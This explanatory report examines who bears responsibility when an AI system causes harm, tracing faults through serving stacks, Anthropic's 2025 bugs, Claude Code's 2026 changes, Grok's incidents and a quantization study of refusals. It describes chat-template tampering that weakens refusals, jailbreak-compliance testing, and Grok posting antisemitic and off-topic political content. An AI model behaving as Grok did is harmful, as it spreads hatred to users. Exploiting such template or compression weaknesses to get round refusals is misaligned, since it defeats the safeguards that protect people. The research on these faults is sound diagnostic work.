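# Who Is Responsible When an AI System Causes Harm: the Model, the Deployer or the Inference Provider

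## What stands between a model's weights and its answers

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, and everything the model can do depends on them. But the file produces no answer until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware, turns a question into the exact form the model learned to read, runs a very long calculation and turns the result back into words. The serving stack is everything that does this work: the particular copy of the weights, chat template, inference engine, sampling settings, caches, routing, filters and hardware.

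The company that trained a model often doesn't run it, and a third company may have built the product people use. If that product gives dangerous advice, deciding who is responsible requires finding where in this chain the advice went wrong. The model developer trains the model and either releases it or sells access to it. The inference provider runs a model and sells access to its outputs. The system provider builds a product around the model and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses the product under its own authority. One company can have several of these roles. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which offers both the GPT models and ChatGPT, while Microsoft builds Copilot on OpenAI's models.

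### The path of a request

When a person types a question into such a product, the product usually sends the model more than the question. It puts system instructions (standing directions on how the model should behave) in front and adds the earlier turns of the conversation. It may also add retrieved documents and a list of tools the model is allowed to call. The system provider usually writes all this, though a deployer can often edit the instructions. The product then sends everything to an endpoint, a network address where one inference provider serves one model.

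A model only continues a sequence of text and has no built-in notion of a conversation. A piece of code called the chat template therefore combines the instructions and messages into a single string, with special markers to show where each speaker starts and stops. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose site hosts many open models, shows two models that use quite different markers even though they grew out of the same base model. It warns that with the wrong markers they would have "drastically worse performance". If the template omits only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

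The developer normally ships a template with the weights, but whoever runs the server decides which template applies. vLLM, an open-source inference engine, lets the operator supply one at launch, as vLLM's *Online Serving* explains. By default, the server ignores any template a customer sends with a request, according to Red Hat's documentation of the engine's settings.

Next, a tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. GPT-4's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, according to *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (2025). The developer also supplies the tokenizer, though some engines use their own reimplementation.

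In the next step, the forward pass, the engine runs the token numbers through the weights and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. The server's operator controls almost all of this step, including the engine, the chips, the caches that save repeated work, and the precision of the weights. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantization, can save money because the model needs less memory and fewer processors. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory, or eleven high-end processors, at its original 16 bits per weight, and 405 gigabytes, or eight processors, at 8 bits. A 4-bit copy would halve the memory again.

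The scores still have to become a word. The engine converts them to probabilities with this formula, where *z* is a token's score and *T* is a setting called temperature:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ(j) exp(z(j)/T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and the rest are ignored, the first has a 73% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature zero the engine always picks the token with the top score, which is called greedy decoding. Other settings exclude unlikely candidates or limit the length of the answer. The engine picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process on the longer sequence until it produces an end marker or reaches the length limit. One different token early on can therefore change the rest of the answer.

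Customers can usually adjust a few of these sampling settings. If they don't, the software's defaults apply, and these differ considerably between packages. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists the defaults for one small Llama model: a temperature of 0.8 and no length limit in Ollama, 0.6 and 20 tokens in Hugging Face's library, and 1.0 and 16 tokens in vLLM's library. According to vLLM's documentation, its server instead uses the developer's recommended values if the release includes them, unless the operator switches this off.

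The serving engine can change a model's scores even when the settings stay the same. Masoudian and colleagues ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters through five serving frameworks with greedy decoding, which removes random sampling. Under vLLM, a Qwen model's scores changed by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, with significant changes on 10 of 11 measures, while the Llama and Gemma models' scores barely changed. But Llama's scores changed by 0.049 under LangChain, a wrapper that used the same loaded weights and only handled the prompt differently. These tests used small models on one consumer graphics card, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other setups. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) studied the same problem in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They ran every engine on their own machines because managed platforms and routers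 add hidden components that the host controls.

Filters may also block or change a request before it reaches the model, or an answer after the model produces it. The developer, the inference provider and the system provider can each add their own. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide these filters, so that a user mistakes their effects for the model's own behavior.

The other layer is tool use. A model can only request an action, such as looking up a patient record, by writing structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The inference provider's software has to recognize that text. The system provider's code then runs the tool, with whatever permissions the system provider or deployer has granted, and sends the result back as a new message. Inference providers evidently differ in how well they handle tool calls, since OpenRouter, a service that passes requests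 on to many of them, uses well-formed tool calls as one criterion for choosing between them.

### Four ways to run a model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer serves its own model. The customer controls what it sends and what it does with the reply, and the developer controls the rest.

A cloud company can also serve a developer's closed model, one whose weights the public can't download. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, serves Anthropic's Claude models this way through its Bedrock service. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the models, and the activity logs go to AWS's monitoring tools. So if a Claude answer on Bedrock goes wrong, Anthropic can't simply look up what happened.

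Who can see the traffic also depends on the contract. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers of that model had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days. AWS's *Data retention* now describes the mode that required this sharing as a legacy setting under which AWS shares nothing with model developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS instead keeps all traffic for this model for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what an automated check flags.

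The company that bills a customer for a model may not be the one that runs it. AWS sells a second Claude offering, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that customers on Microsoft's Foundry platform pay through Microsoft, but Anthropic runs the models, even when they are on Microsoft's hardware. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft itself runs the OpenAI models on its cloud.

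Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so many companies can sell access to what is nominally the same model. OpenRouter lets customers choose among copies stored at 4 to 32 bits per weight, or at a precision listed as "unknown". If the customer states no preference, OpenRouter picks a host partly at random, favoring those that do well on price, speed and reliability. A host that doesn't support a requested setting may ignore it, unless the customer has ruled such hosts out. The model's developer has no part in choosing the host, the precision or how settings are handled.

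Finally, a deployer can run the weights itself, on its own hardware or on rented machines. It then controls every layer and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can also check exactly what input the model receives, because vLLM's server can return the fully assembled prompt. But it needs the hardware and expertise, and it has no outside party that might notice a problem.

The table shows the usual arrangement, which contracts can change. In each cell, the party before the slash controls the layer, and any party after the slash can see it. "Customer" means the system provider, or a deployer that built its own system.

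| Layer | Developer serves its own model | Cloud company serves a closed model | Third party serves open weights | Deployer runs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Developer / not the customer | Developer / not the customer | Developer / anyone | Developer / anyone |
| Served copy and its precision | Developer / developer | Cloud company, on terms with the developer / not the customer | Inference provider / customer sees a label at most | Deployer / deployer |
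| Chat template and tokenizer | Developer / developer | Cloud company, on terms with the developer / not the customer | Inference provider / inference provider; anyone can read the developer's original | Deployer / deployer |
| Engine, caches, hardware | Developer / developer | Cloud company / cloud company | Inference provider / inference provider | Deployer / deployer |
| Sampling settings | Customer, within the developer's limits / both | Customer, within the cloud company's limits / both | Customer asks, inference provider applies / inference provider | Deployer / deployer |
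| Filters | Developer and customer / each its own | Cloud company and customer / each its own | Inference provider and customer / each its own | Deployer / deployer |
| Instructions, tools, permissions | Customer / customer; developer sees what enters the prompt | Customer / customer; cloud company sees what enters the prompt | Customer / customer; inference provider sees what enters the prompt | Deployer / deployer |
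| Logs of prompts and answers | Developer and customer / each its own | Cloud company and customer / each its own; developer only by agreement | Inference provider, any router and customer / each its own | Deployer / deployer |

The third column is the difficult one for an investigator. The developer knows how the model should behave but sees nothing of what happened, and the customer who saw the bad answer can't see the layers that may have produced it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recounts that researchers call this the "accountability horizon", meaning that companies see little of the supply chain beyond the partners they have contracts with. Schnurr notes that a company buying a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer.

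Inconsistent terms make responsibility harder to assign. In the EU AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act also covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats these two kinds of provider and the deployers as the Act's three tiers. The inference provider isn't a named role in the Act. On OpenRouter, however, "provider" means the company that hosts the model. AWS uses "model provider" for the company that trained it, as does Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which lists hosting services separately. The meaning of "deployer" also varies. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) it means whoever adapts a model to a specific use, which under the Act would often be the system provider's job.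 A contract that makes "the provider" answerable for errors could refer to any of three companies, so it's safer to name the company and state what it did.

### An invented case: the triage assistant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort emergency patients by urgency. A software company built the assistant on an open-weight model and runs it through an inference provider. The provider served a 4-bit copy of the weights with an outdated chat template. The assistant told a patient with signs of a stroke to wait, and the patient was injured.

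Here the hospital is the deployer and the software company is the system provider, as in the table's third column. The facts so far fit three different explanations, so it is too early to blame the 4-bit copy or the old template, even though both look like mistakes.

A **model fault** is harmful behavior that appears when the weights run as their developer specified. If the original weights, run with the current template and the recommended settings, also produce the advice that this patient should wait, the inference provider's shortcuts may have made no difference.

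A **stack fault** is harmful behavior that appears, or becomes more frequent, because the serving stack departs from that specification. For example, the old template might have garbled the system instructions, or the compression might have made the model worse at distinguishing urgent from less urgent symptoms.

A **deployment fault** comes from how somebody built or used the system around the model: its instructions, tools, permissions and supervision. Perhaps the software company never instructed the assistant to refer patients with suspected strokes straight to a doctor, or the hospital let its advice reach patients unchecked by a nurse. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the similar example of a chatbot that fails to connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a particular school's map and for local gun shops. In that example, responsibility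 shifts from the model's developer toward the designer of the chat interface, who had cut the memory between turns and launched without safeguards.

These categories depend heavily on what the developer specified. Some developers release chat models without a chat template, according to vLLM's documentation, which leaves the operator little to depart from. The same injury can also involve both a stack fault and a deployment fault, because a nurse who read every answer might have caught the bad advice whatever its origin.

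Because sampling involves chance, the evidence will often consist of rates. Suppose the assistant gives the dangerous advice in 2 of 100 runs when the weights run as specified, and in 10 of 100 on the inference provider's stack. If the stack's changes never prevented a bad answer, they caused eight of those ten, but nobody can say for sure whether this patient got one of the eight.

### Cause, fault and who pays

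The cause of the behavior is a technical question, and even a firm answer would settle only one of three questions that people tend to confuse. Who was at fault depends on what each party should have done, so a party can cause the behavior without being at fault, or be at fault for behavior it didn't cause. An engine can change answers just by rounding in a different order, which is the likely reason for the Qwen result under vLLM, and it's hard to call that careless. The software company might be at fault for a stack error it didn't create if it picked the cheapest endpoint for a medical product and never tested it. Fault also depends on what a party could control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system doesn't by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

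The law determines who must pay or report, and that party may have done nothing careless. The EU's revised product liability rules, for example, extend strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective components and software. A company may also have to report an incident even if its part of the system worked perfectly.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 AI incidents, records roles separately from causes, and an investigator could do the same. It records who was the deployer and who was the provider under the AI Act. Separately, it has the coder name the component that failed or that the harm acted through, and then that component's supplier. For the triage assistant, the deployer is clearly the hospital and the provider is clearly the software company. The component's supplier has to stay open for now. It is the inference provider if the compressed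 copy or the template as served failed, and the model developer if the weights themselves failed.

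## Recognizing faults in the serving stack

A broken website usually shows an error message, but a language model on a broken serving stack often keeps writing fluent text of lower quality, and most people will blame the model. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that the same wrong output can have several causes, each needing a different repair.

The table lists the layers where faults arise. Hidden instructions usually count as deployment faults, since somebody chose to write them, but a user can't easily tell them from other faults.

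| Layer | What goes wrong | What people see | Why it looks like the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Requests reach a server with the wrong setup | Some users get poor answers while others notice nothing | An affected user gets poor answers again and again |
| Hardware and compiler | The chips or the compiled code get a token's probability wrong | Stray foreign characters, broken code, odd words | The errors come and go, like ordinary randomness |
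| Sampling | Wrong temperature, length limit or selection code | Rambling, clipped or strangely worded answers | The text is fluent, so the model seems to lack ability |
| Cache and stored history | Earlier text goes missing, or the wrong text comes back | Forgetting, repetition, pointless tool calls | It resembles weak reasoning |
| Chat template | Markers or instructions end up in the wrong place | Ignored instructions, answers to requests the model should refuse | It resembles poor safety training |
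| Hidden instructions | Somebody adds or changes text that users can't see | Sudden opinions, off-topic remarks, a new tone | The opinions seem to be the model's own |
| Filters | A filter blocks too much or too little | Refusals, missing passages, or content that never used to get through | It resembles trained caution, or a lack of it |

A mismatched chat template can weaken a model's refusals as well as garble its text. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models complied with requests they would otherwise refuse because the format differed from the one used in training. Someone who saw only the answers would probably blame the safety training. Fogel and colleagues also showed that tampering with a chat template can change a model's behavior without changing its weights.

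A filter that works well can hide a model fault for months, until the filter fails or the customer moves to a host without that filter.

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude models complained that answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate bugs in routing, server configuration and sampling, which overlapped in time.

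| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Lost top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Fix or rollback | From September 4, complete on September 18 | September 2 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |
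| Share of requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Share on Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | None | None |
| Share on Google's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% of requests | None | None |

The routing bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. Anthropic didn't explain why these servers handled short requests worse. The effect was small until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more ordinary requests to them. The worst hour was on August 31.

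Even the 16% figure understates how many people were affected. Anthropic reported that about 30% of those who used Claude Code, its programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Because the routing was "sticky", a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. One programmer could therefore get poor responses all week while a colleague using the same model for the same kind of task saw nothing unusual.

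The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Of the three faults, this one looked least like a weakness of the model, because the answer to a question in English might contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

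The third bug involved how Anthropic's software chooses each token. Once the model has scored every possible next token, the software keeps the most likely ones, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 99% or 99.9%. It then draws one of them at random. This method, called top-p sampling, avoids most nonsense. But the software first has to find the most likely tokens, and Claude is so large that the scores are spread over dozens of chips. Sorting them exactly used to be slow, so Anthropic used an approximation.

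In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens highest, and the most likely token could be lost. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper problem in the approximate method the servers used to find the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

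Suppose the model's weights give the right next word a probability of 90% and two wrong words 6% and 4%. If the software mistakenly drops the right word, it picks the 6% word 60% of the time and the 4% word 40% of the time.

This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes, a batch being the set of requests that a server processes together. The number of other people using the server could therefore affect whether a customer's answer went wrong. The bug's behavior also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one try and fail on the next, so one clean rerun would have proved little. Anthropic never managed to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. It eventually switched to exact sorting, which had become fast enough.

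### Why it took weeks to find them

Thirty days passed between the first bug's appearance and the first fix for it. Complaints started in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and didn't begin investigating until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. The three bugs also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the complaints seem contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

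Anthropic also expanded its public account in stages. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that an early notice covered serving bugs that had affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On September 9, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two further bugs, affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. An incident report based on the September 9 notice would have missed Opus 3.

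Some engineers thought better testing would have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who saw no sign of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers normally run whenever code changes. Hearn has a point, since checking that the most likely token survives sounds simple, but the check would have had to run with many batch sizes and configurations to catch this bug. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the servers that customers use. The continuous tests matter most for the routing bug, because a test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect a request sent to the wrong one.

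### Claude Code in 2026: a fault in the product

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had become worse, mostly at programming. This time the servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes to the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the interface through which other companies use Claude.

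On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code stored conversations. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, making the session cheaper and faster to resume. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working on a task without any record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder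 to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Later, engineers removed instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

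These were deployment faults, because Claude Code sent the model a lower effort setting, an incomplete history or a bad instruction, and Anthropic's servers processed the requests as sent. A company that had built its own programming tool on the same models would have had none of these problems. The August 2025 bugs, by contrast, also affected customers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's API.

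Customers didn't readily accept the explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic had at first implied that users were largely to blame. Many suspected the company was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had deliberately lowered the effort setting and announced the change inside the product. Shorter reasoning saves both the user's time and the company's computing power, so we can't tell from the change alone which of the two Anthropic meant to save.

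Estimates of the damage that month also varied widely. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. The figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3%, which is the effect of one instruction on one test.

### Grok and its hidden instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also blamed text outside the model when its chatbot Grok misbehaved on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that on May 14 somebody had made an unauthorized change to the bot's instructions, telling it to give a specific answer on a political topic, according to IT-Online. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking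 about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's system instructions.

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that ran before the model brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said this code was separate from the underlying language model. After testing different versions of the instructions, it blamed three lines, which were instructions to be blunt and not fear offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these lines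 together made Grok repeat whatever hatred was already in a thread.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Engadget reported that Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was only echoing users. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions days earlier, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Experts Czopek consulted thought training had probably contributed along with the instructions, and one pointed out that some of Grok's training material came from X. An expert quoted in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* thought a real fix would probably require retraining the model.

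The instructions and the weights can both be causes. A model that praises Hitler when told to be blunt and engaging may well have a fault in its weights that the instructions only brought out. Giving the same three lines to other models would help test this. The answer matters to businesses that build on Grok, because they would inherit a fault in the weights but not one in the code behind the X bot.

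A few days later, xAI used instructions to work around a problem in a model. Its newest version, Grok 4, had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI added an instruction against this, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a note in the published text that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." So when a company fixes a problem by changing the instructions, that doesn't prove the instructions were at fault.

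### What outsiders could check

A company that runs its own model has reason to prefer an explanation that places the fault outside the model's weights. It can replace an instruction or some code within hours, but retraining is expensive, and a fault in the weights raises doubts about every product built on them. Outsiders should therefore ask which parts of such an explanation they can test.

Outsiders could test some of this with Grok, largely because xAI had started publishing its instructions after the May incident. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the instructions xAI had published at different dates. By July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, without these instructions, was much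 more neutral. This is good evidence that xAI's instructions caused much of the political slant, but it does little to explain the Hitler posts, which xAI blamed on lines that its code had added behind the scenes.

Even less information was available about the May incident. xAI didn't reveal how the change had happened or who was behind it, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok gave its own account of the instruction it had received, but chatbots often invent such accounts.

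Outsiders could also check only some of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic published code that reproduces the compiler bug, so an engineer with access to the same type of chip could confirm the bug was real. A customer who had kept dated answers could look for stray Thai characters in those from August 25 to September 2. But only someone with Anthropic's logs could confirm that 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, or that no fourth cause existed.

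### Crashes are easier to count than bad answers

The cases so far became public because many people complained. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, had access to a less selective source, the internal incident records of a Microsoft service that runs AI models. They classified all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 by cause:

| Category | Incidents | Share | Typical problems |
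|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty machines, badly configured deployments |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers, invalid outputs |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during rollouts, misconfigured alerts |

Hardly any of these incidents resemble the Claude or Grok cases. Invalid outputs made up about 19% of the configuration group, or roughly five of the 156 incidents. Every incident came with an error code, so the sample would probably have missed a server that returned well-formed but wrong answers. Automatic monitoring caught 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them, but that rate can't be expected for faults without an error code. When an incident had several causes, the engineers recorded the first one mentioned in its summary, so the shares don't show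 how often faults combined.

Bajaj looked at incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts, and found that monitoring had missed 53% of the 36 that could be verified. This figure needs caution because incidents that end up in court are hardly typical, and Bajaj's examples of AI failures include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which is a different kind of system. Neither study shows how often inference providers serve worse answers without anybody noticing.

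Anthropic and xAI blamed eight faults on something other than the weights: three in 2025, three in Claude Code, and one in each of the two Grok incidents. None is known to have caused physical injury. On July 9, 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdogan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values, and prosecutors opened an investigation, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Only the timing links this to xAI's faulty update. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning probably also used up paying customers' allowances faster, and Anthropic reset everyone's limits in response.

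The other six are known to have led only to worse, false or offensive answers, though some Claude Code users canceled their subscriptions over the combined decline. Some damage may also surface later. Kennedy warned that inexperienced programmers wouldn't notice the defects in the code Claude wrote. If one causes a loss a year from now, few people will think to check which version of Claude Code introduced it.

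## Judging whether a compressed copy still behaves like the tested model

Developers usually test a model's safety at its original precision, but many people use a compressed copy. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). The triage assistant also ran on a 4-bit copy. If such a copy behaves differently from the original, the developer's safety results may not apply to it.

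### What rounding does to the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, the list is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives, as *OCGQuant* (2026) explains. Each block of 16 weights shares a scale, a number that multiplies the values in the list to fit that block. The software calculates the scale by dividing the largest weight in the block by 6.

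Suppose the largest weight is 0.30, so the scale is 0.05. This is what happens to five of the 16 weights, leaving out a second scale that NVFP4 applies to larger groups:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Nearest value on the list | Weight in the copy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| −0.11 | −2.2 | −2 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.075 | +0.005 |
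| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

The second weight has the largest error because the list has no value between 4 and 6. Billions of small errors like these slightly change the model's score for every token.

Inference providers accept the errors from compression because a compressed copy uses less memory and can serve more requests on the same hardware. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 8-bit and 4-bit formats among the features that maximize the number of requests a server can handle.

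Compressing a model often reduces its ability only slightly. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the 4-bit copy of a model with 375 billion parameters lost an average of 0.6 points across seven tests. But an average can hide larger changes on individual tests. The 4-bit copy of a smaller K2-Horizon model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 3.7 points lower than the 8-bit copy at following instructions and 1.8 points higher on school mathematics. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead found a weakness in mathematics, where the 4-bit copy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 3.8 points, compared with only 1.3 in general knowledge.

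### Separating real changes from noise

None of those tests shows whether a copy still refuses harmful requests. Kaya studied this in November 2026 with three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. One test measured how often a model continued a harmful reply already under way, and the other how often it complied with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals. Kaya gave each copy the same requests as its original and used another language model to classify whether the replies complied. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data.

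Kaya first needed to know how often the judge's labels change when nothing important has changed. The original model produced identical text when run twice with greedy decoding. An 8-bit copy predicts ordinary text practically as well as the original, yet it worded most replies differently, because a tiny change in the scores can change which of two closely scored tokens is chosen early in a reply. Between the original and the 8-bit copy, the judge's label changed for 9.6% of requests with Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% with Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% with Qwen3-4B.

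These changes nearly canceled out. For Llama, about 25 of the 562 replies became harmful and about 32 stopped being harmful, so the overall rate of harmful replies fell by only 1.2 percentage points. An example of a request that the original refused and the compressed copy answered therefore doesn't prove that compression made the model more harmful. Even an 8-bit copy that is no more harmful overall will produce dozens of such examples, along with a similar number in the other direction.

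Kaya therefore counted the changes in both directions, which should split about evenly if there is no real effect. On 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya had held back for the final test, the 4-bit Llama copy refused or otherwise failed to comply with 54 that the original had complied with, and complied with 13 that the original had not. Chance would produce such a lopsided split about once in two million tries. The original complied with 45% of the prompts, and the copy's rate was 10.3 points lower. However, the copy also refused 15.2% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, up from 9.5%, so it had not become a better judge of harm.

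Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. Its 4-bit copy continued harmful replies 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%, though it showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. Kaya also labeled a sample of replies by hand and found a much larger increase, 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 points. The judge had missed many replies that had only begun to give harmful content when they reached the length limit. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

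### Is it the size of the error or its pattern?

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights would damage refusal by giving the two affected models artificial errors of the same size as the real rounding errors. Some versions had the real errors in shuffled order, and others had random noise. Kaya also made versions with half and double the real errors, and versions with the real errors reversed, so that a weight the software had rounded up by 0.01 went down by 0.01 instead.

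| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B: harmful replies continued | Llama-3.2-3B: jailbreaks complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The change in compliance grew almost in proportion to the real rounding error and appeared to reverse when the error was reversed, although neither reversed result was significant alone. Errors of the same size in a different pattern had an average effect close to zero. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the particular pattern of rounding, not just on the weights being disturbed. But six artificial errors per model is a small sample. In Llama, the three shuffled errors had almost half the effect of the real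 one on average, so the size of the error may matter somewhat too.

Checking only general quality can miss a change in how a compressed model responds to jailbreaks. In the version of Llama with half the real error, the ability to predict text had barely changed, probably by too little for a routine check to detect, but the rate of compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

Kaya compressed Qwen2.5-3B and Llama with Q4_K_M, a nominally 4-bit format from the open-source inference engine llama.cpp. This changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's, but neither model shifted in a clear direction. The format uses 5 bits per weight once the scales are included, but that doesn't explain Qwen's result, because another copy with 5 bits per weight did make Qwen continue harmful replies more often. AWQ, a method that uses sample text to decide how to round, reproduced Qwen's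 change but not Llama's. Kaya found nothing that predicted which copies would change.

### Why other studies disagree

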